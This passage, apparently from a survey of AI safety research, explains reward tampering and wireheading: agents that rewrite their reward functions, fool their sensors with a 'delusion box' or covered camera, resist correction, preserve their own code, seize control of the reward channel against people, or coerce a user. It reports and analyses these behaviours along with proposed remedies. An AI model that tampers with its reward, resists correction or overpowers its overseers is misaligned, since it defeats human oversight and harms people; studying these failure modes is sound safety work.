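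### Three assumptions about the reward function

These results hold only if some arrows are missing from the diagram. Everitt and colleagues state this as three assumptions, which they think would be easy to overlook without a diagram.

An agent may have a reason to change its reward function if the function isn't private, meaning that it can directly affect the state of the world. For example, if others can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. A company would create the same kind of incentive if it inspected an agent's reward function before deciding where to use the agent. The agent could then gain, by the standards of its current function, from how the company would respond to a different one.

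The reward function also has to be uninformative, meaning that it provides no evidence about how the world will behave. Otherwise a TI-considering agent might change its reward function to learn something useful from the user's reaction. This assumption is unnecessary for a TI-ignoring agent, because it plans as if it will never observe its later reward functions.

Finally, the reward function has to be state-based, which means it scores a future step using only the state of the world at that step, not the reward function the agent will have by then. A function that rewarded the agent for whatever score it recorded later would violate this. The agent would still be applying its present function, as the design requires, but it could do better under that function by making its later functions give higher scores, so it would have the same incentive as the standard agent.

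Reward functions in self-directed learners could easily fail these tests. For instance, a learner might earn reward for improving its training score, which depends on the reward function. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions often won't hold in full and offer them as a way to judge particular cases.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

An earlier paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), reached related conclusions without diagrams. It covers agents that can change their utility function or policy at any step. In one example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum.

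A hedonistic agent, like a standard agent, evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The command is optimal for this agent because it gives a score of 1 at every step, and no policy can do better. With a discount factor of γ, those scores add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. After typing the command, the agent has no incentive to play well. In the worst case, its only goal is to survive to keep collecting its score, which could make it hard to stop. In milder cases, it is indifferent to being shut down.

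An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions. Typing the command doesn't change the value it calculates, so the agent may or may not type it. It could also damage its own circuits by accident, because its forecasts don't include how the damage would change its behaviour.

A realistic agent also judges outcomes by its present utility function, but it correctly predicts what its modified self would do. It doesn't type the command, because a future self that gave every position a perfect score would win fewer games. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function. In their model, each action includes choosing the next policy. If a candidate policy would act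 worse after a possible observation, adopting it lowers the agent's expected utility now, so an optimal agent doesn't adopt it.

The theorem covers only situations that the agent actually reaches, and it assumes that neither the utility function nor the world responds to the modifications themselves. Within those limits, designers don't have to penalize self-modification. This is useful because some modifications, such as those that make the code faster, are beneficial, and a penalty for only the harmful ones would be hard to write. But the theorem doesn't rule out the agent altering the chessboard program so that it reports wins.

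Realistic agents are the same as the TI-considering agents of the 2021 paper, and they too resist designers who want to correct a badly specified utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues add two more problems. A realistic agent that learns its values by letting its utility function change with experience would prefer to turn itself into one that has stopped learning. A realistic agent might also remove its own tendency to explore, because exploration usually lowers expected utility. Both would be serious losses for a self-directed learner.

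The ignorant agent and the TI-ignoring agent evaluate the future in the same way, but the 2016 paper presents this as a danger and the 2021 paper as a way to keep agents correctable. Both descriptions are accurate, because an agent that is indifferent to changes in its reward function won't resist correction, but it also won't take care to prevent accidental changes. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the function from accidents or letting the user change it matters more in a given case.

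### Agents that learn their reward function while they act

The conflict between resisting corrections and ignoring them arises because the agent treats its current reward function as final. Designers could instead have it treat people's feedback as evidence about a reward function it doesn't yet know. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can go wrong when an agent learns the function and maximizes it at the same time.

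The running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Being a banker is easier, so the child gets a reward of 10 with the banker goal and 1 with the doctor goal. How much the child gains by choosing which parent to ask depends on how the parents' answers are related.

Suppose the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know what they agree on. Asking either parent reveals an answer that was already fixed. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning process uninfluenceable, because the reward function depends only on the environment and the agent's actions affect only what it finds out.

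If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask. This process is riggable, which means that the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with. The child will ask the mother even if doing so loses it one point under both goals, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can be made wasteful in this way by relabelling its reward functions, so that its best policy does worse than some other policy for every reward function the agent might learn.

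Some processes fall in between, as they are unriggable but the agent can still influence them. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the chance of "banker" is one half whomever the child asks, so the child can't shift the average. But when the parents would have disagreed, the child's choice of whom to ask still determines the goal.

Suppose an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black. It is meant to get a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions for the two sides without swapping the sides themselves. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but an agent that makes the swap is rewarded for losing. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent will make the swap.

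Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid with a father one square to the west, a mother two squares to the east, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as the correct standard and compared an ordinary learner, which followed the first parent it asked, with one that had an uninfluenceable learning process.

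When both agents knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the uninfluenceable learner went straight to the money and earned 9.9. The ordinary learner went to ask the mother first anyway, and earned 9.5. When both knew that either parent would say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoided asking. Until it asked, its learning process gave the two goals equal weight, so it valued heading for the money at 4.9. By the correct standard it earned −0.1, while the uninfluenceable learner fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

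When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary learner asked the father because he was closer. It expected an average reward of 5.2 but actually earned 2.45, because the mother would have disagreed half the time. The uninfluenceable learner earned 5.0.

### Evidence, forecasts and sealed envelopes

Everitt and colleagues analyse two ways to build an uninfluenceable learner. In direct learning, the agent tries to maximize the intended reward function, which it treats as an unknown fact, and uses feedback as evidence about it. The agent's actions can't change the intended function, but they can influence the feedback.

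A second rule for reading diagrams is that if every path from a node to a reward passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence that node is to make it more informative. A robot might wipe its camera lens for this reason. Under assumptions like the earlier three, feedback affects a direct learner's reward only through what the learner does next, so the learner has reason to seek feedback that is more informative about what the users intend. In the grid, it goes to the user as soon as it can. It would also disregard a source it had identified as untrustworthy.

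The weak point is how the agent interprets feedback. It needs to know how likely each message would be under each possible intention. It can't learn this from experience because it never observes the intended reward, so the designers have to specify it. Suppose the agent initially considers the user equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and the designers' formula makes the message "diamonds" nine times as likely if the user wants diamonds as if the user wants rocks. One such message raises the probability of diamonds to 90 percent. If the formula doesn't distinguish real messages from corrupted ones, a corrupted message will have the same effect. A wrong formula can also make the agent dismiss a correction it should accept.

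The alternative is a counterfactual reward function, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward function that will be in an envelope in an hour can write its own and put it there. It can't affect its reward function if it must instead maximize the one that was there an hour ago, or the one that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. In the last case, it can still put a note in the envelope, but the note won't show what would otherwise have been inside.

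In practice, designers pick a simple, safe policy, and the agent predicts which reward function the users would have given it under that policy. In the grid, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The user would have set the function to reward diamonds, so the agent gathers the diamond whatever it has done to the parameters. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent can learn to predict this if users update the function in the same way in the actual situation as they would under the safe policy, so designers don't have to supply a formula. But the agent may ignore a real correction if users would never have made it under the safe policy, which might be the case when a user objects to something new the agent has just done.

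Both kinds of learner have an advantage over a TI-ignoring agent because they plan for corrections that haven't happened yet. For example, a learner that isn't sure whether people value a vase has a reason not to break it. But both can take a lot of computation, and both may go too far to get information. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

These guarantees require people to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Yet people want to be able to intervene mainly because they expect to get the learning process wrong. Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent learns about the intended function but is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process itself. If the learning goes badly, users can replace the process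 with one that always returns the present reward function. The agent would have no reason to stop them or to help them.

### Perfect planners and trained systems

If the diagram is accurate and the agent optimizes the objective it shows, these guarantees don't weaken as the agent becomes more capable. But they cover only tampering. A current-reward agent in CoastRunners would still circle the lagoon, because its current reward function rewards that. The theorems also describe agents that choose optimally, and real systems make mistakes.

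Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, tested how much the 2016 theorem depends on perfect choices. They let a realistic agent choose actions that are worse than the best one by up to a small amount ε. Because the agent discounts the future, a harmful change to itself can look cheap if the harm comes late. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 1 that is 20 steps away counts as only about 0.12 today, so an agent that tolerates errors of that size might accept it. In the worst case, the value lost after t steps of possible self-modification is

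`ε / γᵗ⁻¹`

up to a limit of 1/(1 − γ), which is everything the agent could have achieved. With an ε of 0.01 and a γ of 0.9, the loss reaches that limit after about 67 steps.

Other kinds of error don't grow in this way. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2 with the same discount factor, however long the agent runs. Errors in its beliefs about the environment or in its discount factor also cause only bounded losses, though the formulas differ. An agent that chooses perfectly avoids any modification that looks harmful by its slightly mistaken standards, so its mistakes don't compound. Tětek and colleagues assume unlimited self-modification and no human correction, and they don't claim that a typical agent would do this badly. Their result shows that being nearly optimal isn't enough for the 2016 guarantee to hold.

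Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a version of current-reward optimization for neural networks that learn from stored experience. When a new experience brings a reward the agent's reward model didn't predict, the method trains two temporary copies of the learner, one with the experience and one without it. It then scores the resulting policies with the agent's current reward model and value estimates. The agent keeps the experience only if training on it doesn't lower the score.

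In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. An ordinary learner used the switch, but the modified learner kept preferring diamonds and did about as well as one trained on the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues got similar results in three other grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, although training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

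The forecasts were necessary because the check was unreliable when the researchers compared the agent's policy only before and after a single training step. The policy changed only after the agent's value estimates had begun to favour the hack, and by then the hack was already acceptable by the agent's "present" standards.

The method also depends on the agent starting with good values. Opryshko and colleagues first trained each agent on experience that contained no hacks. In one grid world, an agent that skipped this training hacked just as the ordinary learner did, while 300 training steps prevented hacking in all ten runs. When the researchers froze the reward model from this early training and removed the check, agents still matched the true-reward learner in five of the seven tasks, and failed where the frozen model contained errors. These agents started with roughly the right values,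 unlike the agent with one diamond and two rocks, which started with the wrong ones. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a method that protects an agent's current values would also protect wrong ones.

In all of these designs, the builders give the agent a reward function, or a model of one, to consult when it evaluates a plan. A language model that learns by Group Relative Policy Optimization receives rewards during training, but the method doesn't give it a reward function to consult when it later writes an answer. Whether the incentives described here apply to such a model depends on what training has led it to aim at, which a diagram of the training set-up can't show.

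## When an agent cannot tell the reward from what it stands for

An agent that leaves its reward function alone can still control the function's inputs, and current-reward optimization doesn't prevent this. If a reward function counts the diamonds in a camera image, an agent that uses that function to evaluate future outcomes can score well by showing the camera photographs of diamonds.

### The delusion box

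*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies an extreme version of the problem, in which a "delusion box" sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At every step, the agent acts on the world and gives the box a program that turns the world's real output into what the agent observes. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged.

Ring and Orseau considered four idealized agents that learn about their environment in the same way but maximize different things. The reinforcement-learning agent finds its reward, a number from 0 to 1, among its observations, so it can have the box report 1 forever. It will do this once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r̄ the average reward it would get without using the box. Using the box is then worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P ×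 r̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that the agent would get a full 1 if there were no box. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

`P > 1 / (2 − r̄)`

An agent that averages 0.5 needs to be about 67 percent sure that the box exists before it switches, and one that averages 0.9 needs to be about 91 percent sure. Doing well at the real task delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, because exploring can make the agent almost certain that the box exists.

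The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 the first time its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and faking the observations with the box takes three, the agent will try to use the box even if it assigns only a 1 in 100 probability to the box existing. The prediction-seeking agent scores by predicting its next observation, so it has the box show something trivially predictable. It learns as little as a surprise-seeking agent that ends up watching a noisy TV, but for the opposite reason.

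Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, avoids constant use of the box. The box shows it the output of its own program, which tells it nothing new about the world. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them. Few designers, moreover, want an agent that pursues only knowledge.

In a second version of the model, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box already gets the maximum reward, so it can only lose the ability to keep getting it. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the best policy for this agent is the same as for an agent that aims only to preserve its own code. The reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and still watch for danger, because the box can leave its other observations intact. A goal-seeking agent has to fake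 the observations themselves, which stops it from seeing threats, so it might first seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard (2011) replied in *Model-based Utility Functions* that agents delude themselves when their utility functions score observations, and that people mostly don't work this way. For example, Hibbard cares about some dogs that are out of sight, and judges that they are reasonably happy from a mental model in which they are resting in the kitchen. Watching a film changes what Hibbard sees but not that model.

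A model-based agent computes utility in two steps. It first infers the most probable model of its environment, q, from its history h of actions and observations. It then averages utility over the histories z of hidden states that the model considers possible:

`u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)`

Suppose a cleaning robot's utility is 1 if the room is clean and 0 if it isn't. The robot sees a dirty room and tapes a photograph of a clean one over its camera. Its history includes the taping, so a good model still puts the probability that the room is clean at only, say, 2 percent, which makes the robot's expected utility 0.02. Cleaning the room would give it a much higher expected utility.

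The difficulty is that designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as a description or picture of a person, and having it match these to structures in its model after a period of exploration. The match may fail, and designers who know nothing about the environment can't write a specification at all. Hibbard demonstrates the method in two small examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

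It also needs an accurate model. Hibbard (2013) accepts this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but points out that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That is a fair answer about bad models, but a utility function can also refer to the wrong part of a good model. Everitt and Hutter (2016) note in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that an agent's sensors are part of the world, so a utility function over states of the world could be "whatever the reward sensor reports". An agent with that function would have a reason to delude itself. Their version of Hibbard's argument therefore requires a utility function that ignores the state of the sensors.

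Even an agent that is not deluded might change the people whose reactions it values. In 2001, Hibbard proposed that AI systems learn to recognize happiness in faces and voices and treat it as reward. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) concedes that such a system might alter people so that they express more happiness.

### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt and colleagues use their causal diagrams to analyse this kind of input tampering. The troublesome path runs

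`action → relation between world and sensor → observation → reward`

In one example, the agent sees only four squares of the grid, and the reward function counts the diamonds the agent sees in the goal area. When the agent steps on a special tile, it tapes a small picture of a diamond over part of its lens. It earns the most reward by covering all four visible squares with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

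A current-reward agent judges imagined futures with its present reward function. It can't easily do the same with its present camera, because the camera takes the world itself as input. Faking the camera's input would hide information the agent needs to navigate, which gives it one reason not to do so. That reason disappears if the reward function has a separate camera.

One remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's entire history of actions and observations. In the grid, the reward function could give reward only if the agent takes one step up, walks right and then stops. Such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But designers who can specify the right policy in that much detail would do better to program it directly.

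The other remedy develops Hibbard's idea by computing reward from the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. This brings back a problem from current-reward optimization, because further training can change how the agent encodes its beliefs. One version of its predictive model might encode 90 percent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first encoding would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans for such changes has a reason to preserve its old predictive model, which would hinder learning. If the agent ignores these changes when planning, it has no reason to influence the predictive model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

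Even then, the reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly, and the beliefs must keep track of the task. In the grid, taping on a fifth fake clears the lens, so the agent has to remember where the real diamonds are to predict what it will see afterwards. If nothing could ever clear the lens, a predictive model trained only on observations would benefit much less from representing the real diamonds.

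### The box and the camera

If a reward function depends on the agent's beliefs, someone has to specify which beliefs count as success. Designers who can't do this may leave the agent to infer from its rewards what they want. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent in this position is likely to tamper with its reward. If people send it a large reward to show that they are satisfied, it may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

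In the main example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is assumed to report correctly how good the world is, so the example sets aside the problem of measuring the right thing. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward, and two hypotheses fit its experience. The "distal" hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the "proximal" hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera sees.

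| Situation | Number on box | Number camera sees | Distal prediction | Proximal prediction | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A better day | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A paper marked "1" covers the box | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

A Bayesian agent updates the odds between two hypotheses according to how much better one of them predicted each observation. As long as the camera sees the box, both hypotheses predict the same reward, so the odds don't change. If the agent starts out thinking the distal hypothesis is 99 times as likely, it will still think so after a million rewards, but one trial with the paper in front of the camera rules that hypothesis out.

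The trial is worthwhile if the agent has enough steps left to benefit from the result. Suppose the agent's ordinary work earns 0.6 per step and it gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 1 percent. If that hypothesis is right, keeping a "1" in front of the camera will earn an extra 0.4 per step. Over a million steps, the expected gain from testing the hypothesis is 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 4,000, and the agent loses only a few steps of work. Over five steps, the expected gain is only 0.02, which is less than the 0.6 the agent gives up by missing a single step of work.

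After the trial, the agent tries to maximize the number its camera records. It hasn't made a mistake, since its reward does come from the camera. The box was already perfectly accurate, so improving it wouldn't help.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen extends the argument beyond numerical rewards to agents that infer people's goals from recordings of their behavior. Such an agent might conclude that people act in order to produce certain recordings, and then take over the recording device, though Cohen allows that this interpretation may be less plausible from the outset.

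### Six assumptions and their weak points

Cohen goes through six assumptions in the interview. Four of them lead to the conclusion that the agent will experiment and then pursue the proximal goal. The other two are needed to conclude that this would be disastrous.

**The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.** Cohen imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to guess early on what each game rewards. But a system that does one narrow task may do it well without such guesses. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* also disputes that training by reward generally produces systems that pursue reward. Cohen answers that any agent that has to learn new goals as it works must treat some observation as evidence about those goals, and can tamper with that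 observation whether or not anyone calls it reward. This seems right for such agents, but it leaves out systems whose goals are settled before they start work.

**The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.** A participant in the forum discussion *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* objects that an agent can form the proximal hypothesis and still decline to test it. For example, a monk may suspect that narcotics would feel better than meditation but refuse to try them because they would change the monk's goals. The monk can refuse for this reason because he already has goals to protect. An agent that regards its goal as unknown and treats its rewards as the evidence about that goal has no such reason to refuse. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which kind of agent developers will build.

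Designers might also make an agent too cautious to experiment. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which considers a reward of −L possible, where L is large. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it can gain little by trying something new and might lose a lot. If L is 100 and an untried scheme has a 99 percent chance of earning 1 and a 1 percent chance of earning −100, its expected value is −0.01, far below the 0.9 that the agent might get from familiar work. When even the agent's best plan looks bad, a trusted mentor takes over. The mentor also takes over at random for stretches of exploration. The probability that such a stretch begins is 10 percent at step 1,000 and 1 percent at step 1,000,000.

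Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own planning never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. If covering the box counts as simple enough, the agent won't be the first to do it. But the guarantee depends on what the mentors do, and it no longer applies to any kind of event a mentor has already triggered. The theorem also concerns an ideal agent that no computer could run exactly.

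**The agent doesn't start with a strong bias towards the distal hypothesis.** This may be the most vulnerable of the six assumptions. Cohen accepts that it fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning at chess" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates chess games and sends out scores. But an agent whose job already requires it to understand computers and cameras needs to add very little to represent the proximal hypothesis.

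A common way to formalize a preference for simplicity is to halve a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. If the proximal hypothesis is 10 bits longer, it starts out about a thousand times less likely, and the expected gain from testing it in the million-step example is still about 390. If it is 40 bits longer, the expected gain is less than a millionth of a single reward, and no rational agent would test it. The conclusion can therefore depend on a few dozen bits, and only experiments can show how strongly a trained neural network favours one reading over the other.

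The interviewers ask whether trainers could create the bias by covering the box themselves and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. The trainers would need a signal for this, such as a button. The agent could then hypothesize that reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button, which is a little more complicated but fits all the data. Cohen thinks enough complications of this kind might make the proximal hypothesis too implausible for the agent to test, and would like researchers to find out.

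**Experiments sacrifice little reward.** Cohen considers this very likely, because a brilliant agent can usually find a test that gives up little reward. It is less likely for an agent whose only actions are chess moves, or for a myopic agent, which cares only about the next few rewards. An agent could also lose all its future reward if people caught it covering the box and switched it off, so it would need a test that they wouldn't notice or would excuse.

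**The agent can act in enough ways to secure control of its reward, and it can discover how.** Taping a "1" to the camera isn't enough, because people would take the "1" down. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short version of the argument by its authors, adds that an agent can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. It would then compete with people for all usable energy.

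This assumption fails if designers restrict the agent's options enough. Cohen suggests sealing the agent in a room with the person who rewards it, and having it care only about rewards it receives before the door opens. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) show in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that, under a further formal assumption, their agent eventually learns that intervening in the outside world won't affect its reward. It could still manipulate the person in the room.

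**A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents if winning is possible.** This is hard to deny when the gap in ability is large enough, but the claim doesn't specify how large that is. One interviewer suggests that several equally capable agents might restrain each other. Cohen replies that they would do better to cooperate, since each could have its maximum reward forever while taking little from the others. But this reply holds only if the other agents also pursue the proximal goal. An agent that had adopted the distal hypothesis would want the box to show a high number, so it would have reason to oppose them.

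### Learning from reward under a consistency rule

Value reinforcement learning, which Everitt and Hutter proposed before the 2022 argument, is a possible solution. The agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, and a rule limits what it may do to get that evidence.

For each state it might reach, the agent predicts both the reward it will observe there and the reward it should get there according to its current beliefs about the utility function. Everitt and Hutter assume that the two predictions agree whenever the sensors are working. If the agent rewires its sensor to report 1, it can be sure of observing a 1, but its beliefs about utility may give a 1 only a modest probability. The rule permits an action only if the two predictions match in every state the action might lead to.

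In one example, a chess-playing agent can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one on which losing is worth +1. Without the rule, it loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1. A reward of 1 after a loss fits only the second function, so the agent expects to become certain that losing is worth +1, and it values this plan at 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent without the rule makes the same choices as an ordinary reward maximizer.

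The rule forbids this plan because the agent is certain to observe a 1, but its beliefs give a 1 a probability of only 1/3. The agent may still lose with an intact sensor, but the value of doing so is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position. The value of any permitted action reduces to the agent's current estimate of how good the resulting state would be, with no term for the observed reward. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives after acting. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change anyone's opinion about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should.

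They also ran a toy simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. An ordinary agent always picked a setting that made the sensor report the maximum reward of 3. Under most parameter settings, the rule restricted the other agent to states where the sensor worked properly.

The method needs a starting set of beliefs about utility that agrees with the agent's predictions of reward when the sensors are intact. Everitt and Hutter derive these beliefs from a few states in which the designers are sure the agent isn't deluding itself. Two such states were enough in the simulation, which had only ten candidate utility functions. The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and they leave longer interactions as an open question. They also assume sensors don't go wrong by accident.

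Choosing the candidate utility functions may be the hardest part. One possible candidate is "whatever the reward sensor reports", which fits every reward the agent will ever receive, whether or not the sensor works. If this candidate has enough weight, the agent may again have a reason to delude itself. Everitt and Hutter suggest that its prior probability may be too small to matter. Another idea is to admit only functions that value all parts of the world about equally, so that a sensor, as a small part, counts for little. Either way, the agent would need to favour the intended reading before it received any reward, which is the same bias that would keep it from testing the camera.

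## Whether training by reward produces a system that aims at reward

The agents in the delusion-box and camera arguments pursue reward, or whatever they take their reward to stand for, because their inventors defined them that way. Nobody defines a goal for a trained neural network; training adjusts its parameters, and researchers then have to find out what it tries to do. It might try to get reward, or it might just have good habits, in which case it may leave its reward function alone even when tampering would increase its reward.

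### Reward as a cause of habits

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes a policy without necessarily becoming the policy's goal. When an action leads to reward, training strengthens the computations that produced the action. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of a robot with a rule to grab whenever its trash detector fires near the centre of its view. Training could build this rule by rewarding the robot for collecting trash, but the rule refers only to trash and an arm movement.

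Group Relative Policy Optimization also doesn't require a model to predict its reward or even have a concept of reward. The 2026 essay *Physics of RL* describes an extreme case, a model that memorizes a table of good actions for every training environment. That model would earn the highest possible reward without reasoning about reward.

A network can also learn a goal that is neither the reward nor what the designers wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level but learned to run to the right. An agent that had learned what it was rewarded for would have gone after the coin wherever it was.

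Turner's argument is about what to expect by default. A network could still learn to represent reward and pursue it, and the argument is weaker for agents built to plan using a reward model.

### Wanting what came before reward

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that agents that plan imagine possible futures and prefer those they have learned to value highly. In his account, when a reward arrives, learning attaches value to whatever the agent was thinking about or doing just before. For example, an agent that has always earned reward by tidying rooms comes to want tidy rooms.

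This agent may know that it could get more reward by rewriting a number in memory. But it has never done so, so it hasn't learned to value doing it. Similarly, someone who has never taken heroin can believe that it would be intensely pleasurable and have no wish to try it.

But this protection may not last if the agent keeps learning. Suppose an agent keeps a value estimate for each action, and after each attempt moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it got. Tidying has an estimate of 0.6. Tampering has an estimate of 0 but gives a reward of 1. At first the agent tampers only by accident, but after nine accidents the estimate for tampering is 0.61, so the agent starts to prefer it. If tampering can set the reward to 100, a single accident is enough. A participant in the discussion of *Physics of RL* describes the same process in an agent that doesn't plan. It tampers a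 little at random, which leads it to tamper more, until it reliably sets its reward very high and stops anyone from changing it back.

Foresight can lead an agent either to avoid tampering with its reward or to seek it out. An agent that cares about tidy rooms and understands how it learns can predict that tampering even once would leave it caring about something else. That would be a loss by its present values, so it has a reason not to tamper, much as a realistic agent declines to type the command that gives it a perfect chess score. But an agent that already cares a little about reward for its own sake can use the same foresight to look for an opportunity to tamper. An agent with no foresight is protected only by luck and by the difficulty of finding a way to tamper, and it is more likely to find one if it gets a bonus for trying new things.

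An agent that never thinks of tampering can still game its reward function. The same participant imagines a powerful agent whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The agent forces the user to exercise forever under threat of death.

### Why training may still favour attention to reward

A habit that helps a model sort lists is of little use for browsing the web, but working out what the grader checks and satisfying it can help with both. If a model practises on many kinds of task, training may therefore strengthen attention to reward in all of them, while strengthening each habit in only one.

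*Physics of RL* turns this intuition into a small mathematical model. It sorts a system's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The expected reward is

`p × s + (1 − p) × l`

where p is the share of attempts that reason about reward, s is the average success of those attempts, and l is the success of the others, which rely on habits specific to the task. Each of the three quantities has an underlying score that training adjusts, its logit. The logit of p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1.

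Suppose a system reasons about reward in only 1 percent of its attempts, and succeeds in 60 percent of those attempts and 40 percent of the others. The gradient for each logit is the rate at which expected reward rises as that logit increases.

| Quantity | Starting value | Pull on its logit | Size at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that reasons about reward (p) | 0.01 | p(1 − p)(s − l) | 0.00198 |
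| Success of that reasoning (s) | 0.6 | p × s(1 − s) | 0.0024 |
| Success of habits (l) | 0.4 | (1 − p) × l(1 − l) | 0.2376 |

Training changes the habits 120 times as strongly as it changes p, because 99 percent of the practice goes to habits. The habits soon succeed more than 60 percent of the time, and reasoning about reward then becomes a disadvantage, so training in a single environment strongly favors the habits.

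Suppose the system trains in many such environments at once, any increase in its tendency to reason about reward in one carries over fully to the others, and habits don't carry over at all. With 120 environments, the pull on p is 120 times as large and equals the pull on the habits.

Even if the pulls are equal at the start, the habits need a smaller change. They only have to rise from 40 to 60 percent to cancel the advantage of reasoning about reward, while that reasoning has to grow from 1 percent of attempts to most of them. In the equations, if all three logits learn at the same rate and skill at pursuing reward doesn't transfer, reasoning about reward in 120 environments peaks at about 1.6 percent of attempts before the habits cancel its advantage. It takes about 300 environments for such reasoning to become dominant. If the skill also transfers fully, 120 are more than enough.

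These numbers are hypothetical and only illustrate how the quantities are related. If the starting share is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, both 120 and 300 become about ten times larger. So a rarer starting tendency delays the takeover, but enough variety can make up for it. *Physics of RL* reports the same pattern in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed in difficulty and in how similar they were to one another. The number of environments needed, plotted against the starting share on logarithmic scales, was close to a straight line.

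The essay acknowledges that its model unrealistically assumes that attempts divide neatly into two kinds and that practice at the task gives no help to attempts that reason about reward. A system that has worked out what the grader rewards still has to write the program, and it will probably use its ordinary programming skill to do so. If the model included this help, reward-seeking would be easier to reach. A participant in the discussion gives a reason to expect less reward-seeking, which is that the model ignores the difficulty of learning a skill. If reasoning about reward only works by drawing on habits, training might do better to improve the habits directly.

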